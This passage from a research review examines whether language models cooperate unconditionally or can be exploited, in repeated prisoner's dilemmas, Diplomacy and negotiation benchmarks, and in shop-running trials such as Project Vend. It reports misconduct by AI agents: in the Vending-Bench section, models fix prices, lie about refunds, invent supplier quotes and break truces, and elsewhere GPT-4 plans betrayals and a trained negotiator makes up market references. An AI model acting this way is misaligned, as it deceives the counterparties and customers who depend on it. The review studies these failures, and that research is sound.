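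By analogy, a base model that has read about many swindles may be easier to train to respond well to them. But exposure to 4chan lowered toxicity by only 1.7 points when the later training used demonstrations, against 11.4 points when it compared preferred and rejected replies. Reading about swindles in general text may therefore do little to make up for demonstrations that show only cooperation.

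The analogy is also limited because both studies used small models. Developers nearly always want less toxic output, but they would want a model to withhold cooperation only in some situations, which is harder than suppressing a behaviour everywhere. Toxicity is also easier to find than exploitation because it usually shows in the wording of a single passage. Exploitation depends on what happened earlier, and the exploiter may be polite, so a toxicity filter could delete a victim's furious reply and leave the swindler's emails in the data.

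## How language models respond to defection in repeated games

A language model that had learned to cooperate without conditions would keep cooperating with a partner who keeps defecting. Researchers can test this in repeated games by choosing the partner's moves and observing how the model responds. Most of the recent models stop cooperating as soon as the partner defects. They are worse at adjusting to the stakes, the length of the game and partners who change every round.

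### Early models

Some early assistants came close to unconditional cooperation. In *Nicer than humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against a partner that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 failed to retaliate even when the partner cooperated less than 30% of the time. Against a partner that always defected, a version of Llama 2 that could see the whole game began to cooperate unconditionally after round 50.

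Llama 3 behaved more like grim trigger and cooperated reliably only with a partner who always cooperated. GPT-4 also behaved like grim trigger in an experiment by Akata and colleagues, where it did not cooperate again after a single defection. But it would resume cooperating when the prompt mentioned that the partner could make mistakes.

### What five models do after each outcome

Pal and colleagues asked five models for a first move and for their next move after each possible outcome of the previous round, repeating each question 50 times. Watching whole games would have shown only how the models responded to situations that happened to arise. The prompt used L and R for the moves, with no reference to cooperation or prisoners. The payoffs were the usual 3, 0, 5 and 1 for a prisoner's dilemma, and the models had to answer with a single letter.

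The table shows how often each model cooperated. As before, CD means the partner had just exploited the player, which here is the model. The last column gives what a partner who always defects would earn over ten rounds if the model kept cooperating at these rates.

| Model | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest strategy | Constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
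| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Forgiver | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% | Win-stay lose-shift | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Grim trigger | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 54% | 100% | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% | Generous tit-for-tat | 29 |

After a partner exploited them, four of the models defected in all 50 trials and Llama defected in 37. A player who always defects earns 50 points against one who always cooperates.

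Forgiver is a strategy that defects only after a partner has exploited it and otherwise cooperates, even after mutual defection. Against a constant defector it plays the same as win-stay lose-shift, so the defector alternates between 5 and 1 points and does as well on average as it would by cooperating. The same is true of Claude and GPT-5. Only GPT-4o was as hard to exploit as tit-for-tat.

Claude became stricter when the prompt described the previous two rounds instead of one. It defected for two rounds after each exploitation, so a constant defector would earn 7 points every three rounds, compared with 9 for cooperating. Llama became more lenient. In the later rounds of a game, it cooperated in 38 of 50 trials after a partner had broken off mutual cooperation, and stopped only when the partner had exploited it twice in a row. A constant defector could earn about 11 points every three rounds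 from it. People in Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's noisy games showed similar patience, but Llama's game had no noise, so a partner's defection could not have been an accident.

### How one sentence can remove the condition

In another version of the experiment, Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" to the prompt. This instruction prohibits taking advantage of the partner but doesn't require the model to tolerate exploitation. Even so, Claude and GPT-4o now cooperated in all 50 trials after a partner had exploited them, and GPT-5 did so in 30. Gemini and Llama still mostly defected.

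When told instead to think about fair outcomes, Gemini cooperated in 48 of 50 trials after being exploited, while Claude still never did. When told to be a saint, every model except Llama cooperated unconditionally, which is a reasonable reading of that instruction.

Competitive instructions instead pushed some models towards defecting regardless of what the other player had done. When the prompt told the models to maximise their own points, Claude defected in all 50 trials even after mutual cooperation, and GPT-4o and Gemini did so in most of theirs. GPT-5 and Llama continued to reward cooperation.

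This sensitivity matters because developers and companies routinely give assistants instructions about how to treat people. A model can retaliate reliably under a neutral prompt but stop when asked to be considerate. The experiment doesn't show why. The models may associate considerate language with text in which people are kind to everyone, which is the kind of association the imitation argument predicts.

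### Stakes and the length of the game

A player should be less forgiving when the game may end soon, because it has less time to benefit from cooperation. Pal and colleagues told the models that the game had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round. Whatever the probability, Claude always played Forgiver and Llama always played grim trigger.

Llama's rule was strict enough that this did not matter. Against grim trigger, cooperating pays at least as well as defecting as long as the chance of the game ending after each round is no more than 50%. Against Forgiver, any chance of ending makes constant defection more profitable, because the defector collects 5 points first and the game may end before the round that pays only 1. If the chance is 50%, a constant defector earns 7.3 points on average against Forgiver, while a cooperator earns 6.

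GPT-5 and Gemini did adjust to the expected length of the game. After exploiting its partner, GPT-5 returned to cooperation in 43 of 50 trials when the chance of ending was 1%, but in only 9 when it was 50%. Gemini became less willing to cooperate in the first round. But a partner could still earn more by departing from either model's strategy than by following it. So a model that responds sensibly to the game's expected length is not always harder to exploit than one that ignores it.

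The researchers varied the stakes in a similar way. Mutual cooperation always gave each player 10 points, and a lone cooperator always got 0. Mutual defection gave each player x points and a lone defector got 10 + x, with x ranging from 0 to 10. As x rises, the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection shrinks and defection becomes more tempting.

Claude played Forgiver for every value of x below 10. If x is 9, a player who always defects against this strategy alternates between 19 and 9 points, averaging 14 per round, but would get only 10 by cooperating. Claude would alternate between 0 and 9 points, although it could get 9 in every round by defecting.

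Other models became more cautious as x rose. Gemini cooperated in the first round in all 50 trials when x was 0 and in only 5 when x was 9. Llama's responses followed no clear pattern. After being exploited, it cooperated in 43 trials when x was 1, in 5 when x was 5, and in 47 when x was 10. When x was 10, mutual defection and mutual cooperation had equal payoffs, so Llama was taking a risk with nothing to gain.

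Pal and colleagues then had the models play actual ten-round games against one another. When the prompt said there would be at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When it said there would be exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of each of its games, and the other four models never defected. Since no model defected before the last round, these games don't show whether the models would retaliate.

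A last round is strategically the same as a game played only once. Yet when the prompt described a single game, Claude and GPT-4o defected in all 50 trials and Gemini in 42. GPT-5 always defected here too, and Llama always cooperated. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini seem to respond more to how the prompt describes the game than to whether any rounds remain. Alternatively, nine rounds of mutual cooperation may have given them a reason to be loyal, as it might give a person.

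Cooperating in the last round is also a fairly harmless mistake, if it is one, because it gives up 2 points against a partner who cooperates. Many developers would prefer an assistant that doesn't betray a reliable partner at the end.

### Reciprocity across 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Ten of the games test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The models saw the full history of play, knew how many rounds there would be, and chose between options labelled with arbitrary letters.

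Average cooperation in the ten games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are hard to compare because the models faced different partners. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played against one another, against themselves and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The nine larger models played only against fixed strategies, once in each combination. Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in 72% of the rounds it could respond to, while GPT-5 Nano's did so in 31%, partly because GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated with them.

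Much of the difference between two models' cooperation rates can come from differences in their partners. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 37% of the time after the first round, compared with 68% for Opus 4.6, a larger model from the same developer. If Haiku had kept its own response rates but met partners as cooperative as those Opus met, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time, which would close nearly half of the gap.

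The reciprocity gap depends less on which partners a model met. The table gives figures for 11 of the 25 models.

| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperated | Cooperates after partner defected | Reciprocity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 79.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 74.7 |
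| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

None of the 25 models came close to cooperating unconditionally. Ministral 14B had the highest rate of cooperation after a defection, at 24.1%, and 20 of the models were below 10%. The models with the smallest gaps withheld cooperation from nearly everyone, which is the opposite of the problem the imitation argument predicts.

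The models may even be less forgiving than people. In Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's games without noise, people cooperated in 13–42% of rounds right after a partner's first defection. But the figures for models also include rounds after a partner had defected many times, when people would also cooperate less.

Affonso describes four types of model. Strict reciprocators, such as Claude Opus 4.6, cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. Grudge-holders, such as the Gemini 3 models, also reward cooperation but cooperate less than 3% of the time after a defection. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, rarely cooperate with anyone. Llama 3.3, the only anti-reciprocator, cooperates more after a defection than after cooperation. The paper's supplement adds moderate and weak reciprocators for the models in between.

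This measurement isn't enough to justify the label "grudge-holder," because tit-for-tat and grim trigger would both score 0% on it. The two strategies differ only in how they respond when a partner who has defected starts cooperating again, and the published table does not report those rounds separately. The Gemini models may hold grudges, or they may play tit-for-tat with fewer lapses than Claude. The boundary between the categories is also loose, since GPT-4.1 cooperated after only 1.5% of defections but the paper lists it as a strict reciprocator.

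One illustration in the paper seems to contradict the table because it quotes a rare response. In it, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates after a partner has defected twice in a row, on the grounds that this benefits both players in the long run. Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 4.5% of 179 defections, or about eight times. The response could look typical because the illustration also gives the model's overall cooperation rate of 71.5%, but that rate is high mainly because the model nearly always cooperated with partners who had cooperated.

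The results for Llama 3.3 are harder to reconcile. It always cooperated after mutual cooperation in the experiment by Pal and colleagues, but in Affonso's it cooperated after only 14.3% of its partners' cooperative moves. The experiments differed in prompt wording, the amount of history, the mix of games and the randomness of the model's answers, among other things. Some of Affonso's ten games also fit the idea of reciprocity poorly. In one, players decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than 60% of them attend, so staying at home is not obviously a favour to anyone in particular. A single reciprocity gap can therefore hide large differences between settings.

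### Last rounds and model generations

Models also differed in how often they cooperated when they knew the game was about to end. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in the tenth and final round (56.9%) as in the ninth (55.6%). Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1% to zero, GPT-4.1's from 47.1% to 1.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 60.9% to 32.2%. Affonso puts human cooperation in the last round of such games at 10–20%.

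Not all language models, therefore, fail to notice the last round. Affonso suggests that the Opus models may value cooperation for its own sake, or may simply not apply backward induction (reasoning from the last round back to the earlier ones). The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Cooperation rates also changed sharply between generations. Among OpenAI's small models, they fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. In Google's Flash series, they rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. All these models learned from large bodies of human text, so Affonso attributes most of the variation to the training each developer adds afterwards. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that assistant training changes how models predict people in repeated games. But developers also change a model's size and training text between versions,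 and Affonso's study could not separate these causes.

### Partners who change every round

Most of the experiments so far gave each model a single partner for the whole game. In everyday life, people often deal with strangers and have to judge them by how they treated others. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations using six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

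The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players earn that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other earns the lower number minus 2. The players earn the most in total if both name 5, but each can earn more by naming a number just below the other's.

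When the models played each game only once, all except GPT-4o nearly always defected. The prompt told them to maximise their own points, so this does not show what they would do by default. Still, Pal and colleagues found much the same result in single games without that instruction.

In the repeated versions, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Some models kept the same partner and saw the last three rounds. Others met a randomly chosen partner each round and saw how that partner had recently behaved. In a further version, they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. The table gives the average payoff, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

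| Game | Same partner | Changing partners, with their record | Changing partners, with their partners' records too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Trust game | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Public goods game | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Cooperation fell in every game when partners changed. The models readily withheld cooperation, defecting 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in their last round. They were much worse at rewarding cooperation, and cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet.

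The models earned less with the fuller records, even though the extra information should have helped them. If a player refuses to cooperate with a known cheat, someone who sees only that player's record sees a defection and may punish a player who did nothing wrong. Knowing how the cheat had behaved would prevent this mistake. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way the prompt presented it, did more harm than good.

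The researchers also varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma. With a fixed partner, cooperation was about the same at 70%, 80% and 90%. This is not necessarily a mistake, because with these payoffs grim trigger makes cooperation worthwhile whenever the chance is at least 50%. But with changing partners, cooperation tended to rise as further rounds became less likely. When models saw only their partners' own records, the average payoff was 1.32 points at 90% and 1.54 at 70%, out of a possible 2. This is the opposite of what should happen, because a higher chance of another round should make cooperation more attractive.

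Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switched to whichever models earned the most. The result was encouraging in repeated games with the same partner, where the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99. If exploiting cooperative models had been the best way to earn points, exploiters would have spread and payoffs would have fallen, as they did in the games played once.

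### What these games rule out

These experiments refute the strong form of the imitation argument for recent models in simple games. Training on human text and helpful demonstrations has not produced assistants that cooperate whatever the partner does.

The evidence better supports the weaker argument, that training can leave some of the conditions on cooperation unsettled. The five models that Pal and colleagues tested responded almost identically after mutual cooperation and after being exploited. After mutual defection, or after exploiting a partner themselves, their cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Models also differed in how they responded to higher stakes, a final round or a new partner. Models would show this pattern if they had learned to retaliate against defection but had learned less about when to resume cooperation, which takes longer records to teach. The pattern could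 also reflect deliberate choices by developers, or the existence of several reasonable strategies.

### The textbook-game objection

The prisoner's dilemma may be the easiest possible test of conditional cooperation, because writing about the game states outright when to cooperate. The argument about imitation concerns learners who must infer this from examples of behaviour. A model that has read that tit-for-tat won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament does not have to infer retaliation from such examples.

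Neutral labels do little to answer this objection. Pal and colleagues called the moves L and R but used the same payoffs as Axelrod. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o recognised a repeated prisoner's dilemma from a description that did not name it, and models named tit-for-tat as their strategy. After the researchers flipped the payoffs, GPT-4o's first-round defection rate rose from zero to 35% when it reasoned first and to 70% when it did not. Its written reasoning still contained part of the familiar story, in which the defector goes free and the cooperator gets the longest sentence. Mistral-Nemo, a smaller model, hardly changed its behaviour. Both are older models, but the result suggests that some apparently strategic play is recall.

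Recall of training text does not fully explain how the models performed. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did well in the prisoner's dilemma because the game is simple or overrepresented in training text. But with a fixed partner, the models did even better in a version of the trust game that the researchers believe nobody had previously tried with AI agents. They did badly in the well-known public goods game. Simplicity fits these results better than familiarity does. Pal and colleagues also note that there is much less research on strategies that use the last two rounds, yet three of their five models produced such strategies that no partner could gain by exploiting.

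Even if models recall the rule, the experiments show that they can act on it, which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 often failed to do. It is uncertain whether they would apply it outside a recognisable game. In all of these experiments, the prompt gives the model the payoffs and an exact record of the partner's moves. An assistant has neither when a customer takes advantage of its generosity, and the customer may be friendly throughout.

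The same objection applies to several tests of newer models. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) uses 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma to compare GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 with older models. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) matches GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other models with fixed strategies, using the standard payoffs. It also counts an answer as a defection after the program fails twice to read it, so unreadable answers could be mistaken for retaliation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) has models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write complete strategies, which then play as computer programs. This method shows what a model would plan to do against any partner, but it also makes it easier for the model to reproduce a textbook strategy.

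A test that avoided the objection would leave the payoffs unstated and require the model to detect for itself that the other player was taking advantage of it. Researchers would also have to repeat the test for each new model, because cooperation has changed so much from one generation to the next.

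## How language models respond to pressure in bargaining and trade

In ordinary bargaining, no move is labelled "defect", so a seller has to notice when a customer's requests for discounts add up to exploitation. Most agreements require concessions from both sides, but a model has a problem if it keeps conceding to someone who gives nothing in return.

### Trusting an attacker

In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of the board game Diplomacy so that peace could benefit everyone. Each year, players score the number of supply centres they control (the territories that support armies and fleets) minus their number of military units. Disbanding units therefore earns points but leaves territory undefended. The researchers proved that in a simplified version with at least six players, everyone can disarm early and nobody gains by breaking the peace, provided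 the others punish anyone who does.

GPT-4 did well in games against copies of itself, in which all seven players gradually disarmed. In later games, an exploiter replaced one of the players. It played like GPT-4 until the others had few units left or three game years had passed, then switched to an attacking program trained by reinforcement learning. Near the end it disbanded its own forces to collect points, and it profited even as the only exploiter in the game.

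Mukobi and colleagues describe the models as "extremely dovish and credulous". In one game, after Germany captured one of England's home territories, England wrote that it was heartening to see Germany upholding non-aggression pacts. Austria said it was worried about Germany's aggression, then disbanded its only unit. In another game, Turkey still counted Russia as a peaceful ally after Russia had captured all of Turkey's supply centres.

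GPT-4 could plan betrayals. Under the ordinary rules, where only one player can win, it planned as England to play along with Germany while preparing a surprise attack. As Austria, it agreed to a demilitarised zone and then used the zone to attack Russia. It was therefore probably too trusting in the welfare game partly because that game was framed as peaceful. But GPT-4 schemed in games against copies of itself, so it is unclear whether it would have defended itself better against the exploiter under the ordinary rules. The evidence is also limited, with only one game for each choice of exploiters, and the models are now old.

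### A shopkeeper that gave away its stock

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Under its prompt, the model owned the business, had the task of making a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set prices and talked over Slack to customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees.

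Customers got concessions mostly by asking. The model handed out many discount codes and let other people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When metal cubes became popular in the office, it quoted prices without checking its costs and sold them at a loss. One employee asked why it offered a 25% employee discount when 99% of its customers were employees. The model agreed this was a good point and announced it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

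The same model refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. This fits what von Recum and colleagues found in public training data, where refusals depend on what a person asks for rather than how the person has behaved.

Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made the model far too willing to grant requests. The company also blames inadequate tools and instructions for many of the failures. Some of the model's mistakes had little to do with generosity. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the model replied only that it would keep the request in mind, though accepting would have pleased the customer and made a profit.

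A follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The shopkeeper now had a system for tracking customers, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers this one of the most effective changes. The shop became much more successful, and weeks with negative profit margins largely disappeared.

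The company also added a second AI agent as the shopkeeper's chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop an item's full price. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots.

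Employees could still take advantage of the shopkeeper. During a vote to name the executive agent, one of them claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion. The shopkeeper believed this and, after more prompting, announced that the colleague, Mihir, was now the chief executive. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tested the system in their newsroom and found creative ways to get free goods. Anthropic suspects that the models made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

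Project Vend shows that a model can be easy to exploit even when told to make a profit, but it can't establish that assistant training was the cause. The case study had no control group, such as a human shopkeeper or a model without assistant training serving the same customers. The models, tools and instructions also changed over overlapping periods, while employees grew tired of pressing for discounts.

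### Agents that negotiate for someone else

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) is a more controlled test in which an AI agent represents a user in one of two tasks and Gemini 3 Flash always plays the other side. In the calendar task, the agent arranges a meeting with someone whose preferred times are the reverse of the user's. In the marketplace task, it buys a product from a seller. Each side has a private reservation price, the worst price it would accept. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60, the buyer scores 1 for a price of $60 and 0 for a price of $100.

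The four models tested (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) nearly always completed the task, but their marketplace scores were close to zero, meaning the seller kept almost all the available gain. They did better at scheduling, although their average results still favoured the other side.

Microsoft Research also scored how the agents negotiated, including whether they gathered information, opened with a favourable offer and tried better options before conceding. GPT-4.1 did poorly on both process and outcome in 95% of marketplace tasks. The other three models usually followed a reasonable process but still got poor deals in roughly 90% of tasks. When the other side tried to manipulate the agent, scheduling results fell substantially for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only one that often refused to deal with manipulative requests.

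Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, tried to correct such weaknesses with SocialRL, a training method that rewards a model for the quality of the final deal. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an assistant with 4 billion parameters, for each of six games. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1, which are comparable only within a row because each game calculates its score differently.

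| Game | What the two sides negotiate | Starting model | After SocialRL | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | How to share books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | How to share food, water and firewood | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist | The price of an advertised item | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| Job Interview | Salary, holiday, position, workplace and company | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.579 | 0.590 |
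| Calendar | A meeting time | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| Marketplace | The price of a product | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.985 |

Hua and colleagues report that even leading models routinely give up contested positions after limited resistance, and may reveal private information without being asked. Their detailed figures, however, are for the small starting model. In Marketplace, it revealed its reservation price or budget in 62% of its opening messages, and its first offer averaged about 96% of the most it was willing to pay. In Craigslist, 53% of its messages as a buyer mentioned its private target price. In one game, its target price was $209 for an item listed at $275. It opened at $209, which left no room to bargain, and ended up paying $275.

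In CaSiNo, two campers negotiate over three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each package is worth 5 points to a camper who ranks that item first, 4 if second and 3 if third. In one game, the starting model asked for all three packages of food, then for only one after a single rejection. If food was its top priority, it gave up 10 of a possible 36 points. A better negotiator would have offered its least valuable packages first.

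GPT-5.5, the newest model in the comparison, captured 98.5% of the available gain in Marketplace without SocialRL, so capable assistants do not always concede. The setup also matters a great deal. As the buyer, GPT-4.1 captured 80.4% of the gap between the two reservation prices in this version of Marketplace, but close to none of it in the benchmark from which Hua and colleagues adapted the game. They do not explain the difference, but it is too large for conceding to be a fixed trait of GPT-4.1.

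### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

For some games, Hua and colleagues also examined a copy of the model trained only to imitate example negotiations. In CaSiNo, they trained both this copy and the reinforcement-learning copy from the starting model. In Craigslist, they applied reinforcement learning after imitation training. "Firm" messages contain wording such as "final offer".

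| Measure | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaSiNo: games in which the model conceded too much | 17.3% | 29.4% | 13.6% |
| CaSiNo: polite messages | 16% | 10% | 59% |
| CaSiNo: firm messages | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| Craigslist: buyer's first offer below its own target | 3% | 71% | 78% |
| Craigslist: polite messages | 53% | 15% | 51% |
| Craigslist: firm messages | 3% | 3% | 23% |

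Of these studies, the one in the first row supports the imitation argument most directly. Training the model to copy examples made excessive concessions more common, while rewarding it for good deals made them slightly less common. Hua and colleagues suggest that imitation can encourage agreeable behaviour without teaching a model how much to concede.

The paper does not say who or what produced the CaSiNo demonstrations. GPT-5.2 wrote the demonstrations in a separate experiment, and if it also wrote these, the model was copying another assistant rather than people. The paper also does not define exactly what counts as conceding too much. It does not report how many games the percentages are based on, so the fall from 17.3% to 13.6% could be due to chance. In the separate experiment, imitating GPT-5.2's moves raised the average CaSiNo score from 0.454 to 0.492, so imitation does not always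 produce a worse negotiator.

In Craigslist, imitation had the opposite effect. For the $275 item with a target of $209, the average first offer would be about $212 from the starting model, $129 after imitation and $111 after reinforcement learning. By the fourth offer, the starting model's average would have risen to about $239, while the trained versions' offers would be close to the target. The share of messages revealing the target fell from 52.7% to 1.0% after imitation.

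Reinforcement learning alone failed to improve the model in Craigslist bargaining. The starting model hardly ever made a low first offer, so training had few successful examples to reward. The model first had to learn to make such offers by imitation. What a model learns by imitation therefore depends on what the demonstrations contain, as the theory of coverage predicts, and demonstrations of firm bargaining can teach a model to be firm.

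In the table's CaSiNo results, the copy trained by imitation most often conceded too much and was the least polite, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning did so least often and was the most polite. Developers may therefore be able to make an assistant harder to exploit without making it rude.

Resisting pressure is only part of conditional cooperation. SocialRL rewards the model for its own result and gives it no reason to treat a fair partner better than a greedy one. In Marketplace, every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses, so the reward also encourages the model to exploit a generous seller. The trained Craigslist buyer also learned to bluff. After imitation, 29.6% of its messages cited market prices or comparable items, up from 3.7%. The game supplied no such information, and the buyer invented some of the references.

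### Why models concede too much

Agents may concede partly because nobody told them to protect an interest, but some concede even with such instructions. The shopkeeper in Project Vend had instructions to make a profit. Microsoft Research reran its tasks with explicit instructions to consult all available information and press for the best possible outcome. GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in the marketplace, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed. All the models remained well below what a user could reasonably expect from a representative.

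Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) also found that instructions had little effect. Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, some of whom asked for friendly bargaining and others for aggressive. Aggressive instructions did not significantly change the chance of a sale or the price a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices. However, participants chose their own instructions, and they were colleagues trading in a friendly market.

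The model representing each person mattered more. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two runs it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Among items that sold in more than one run, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more on average than Haiku and saved buyers $2.45. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 that Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38. Because both models are trained assistants, a difference in bargaining skill seems a more likely explanation than assistant training in general, though the models may also differ in how agreeable they are.

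A lack of skill could also explain the marketplace results, in which three models pushed back and still got poor deals. The SocialRL copies had mixed results on games they had not trained on. Training on Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, but training on Deal-or-No-Deal lowered it slightly, to 0.150. Training on Calendar cut the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167. If one general habit of agreeing caused the poor results, unlearning it in one game should have helped in all of them. The games seem to require separate skills, though reinforcement learning may also have taught tactics too narrow to change a general habit.

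An explanation based on agreeable training data must also account for recent Claude models, which have been ruthless in simulated trade. Andon Labs, which helped run Project Vend, tests models in Vending-Bench, where each model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 and formed a price-fixing cartel. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all used deceptive practices, such as lying about refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and earned less.

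TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rival businesses. GPT broke two truces and Kimi broke one. The models were not cooperating unconditionally, and if their rivals were keeping the truces, they were not cooperating conditionally either. Pal and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma when they told models to maximise their own points.

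Ratings that reward agreeableness are another possible cause. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) suggest in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that such ratings could make a model concede too early even when it can reason well about the negotiation. They did not test this hypothesis, but they cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters' preferences partly explain why assistants tend to tell people what they want to hear.

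The CaSiNo comparison cannot separate the effects of ratings from those of imitation, because Hua and colleagues started with a fully trained assistant. To separate them, researchers would need to train copies of one base model, some on demonstrations alone and others on both demonstrations and ratings, and have them all bargain with the same partners. They would also need to vary how often the demonstrators refuse to concede, since the Craigslist result shows that imitation can make a model firmer.

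## The reply that models can reason out the right response in context

A model that has seen few demonstrations of refusal might still refuse at the right moment. It can infer from the conversation what the other side is doing, recall what people have written about reciprocity, and respond accordingly. If models do this reliably, gaps in the demonstrations matter much less. Lampinen and colleagues found that passive learners can acquire a strategy of experimenting, which makes this kind of reasoning more plausible.

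Recent models can produce this kind of reasoning. In one experiment from *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the prisoner's dilemma with a partner who had a cooperative reputation. The partner defected in the first round and then showed a regretful face. Claude wrote that the regret was encouraging, but that the partner might think it could defect without consequences if Claude kept cooperating. Claude defected and said it would cooperate again once the partner did, a condition for forgiveness that is hard to learn from demonstrations.

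To respond well in this way, a model has to:

1. notice that the other side is taking advantage
2. infer what kind of partner it faces and how that partner would react to a refusal
3. evaluate which response is best
4. act on that conclusion.

If a model got each step right 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only 66% of the time. The steps are therefore worth testing separately.

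### Networks that learn to adapt during a game

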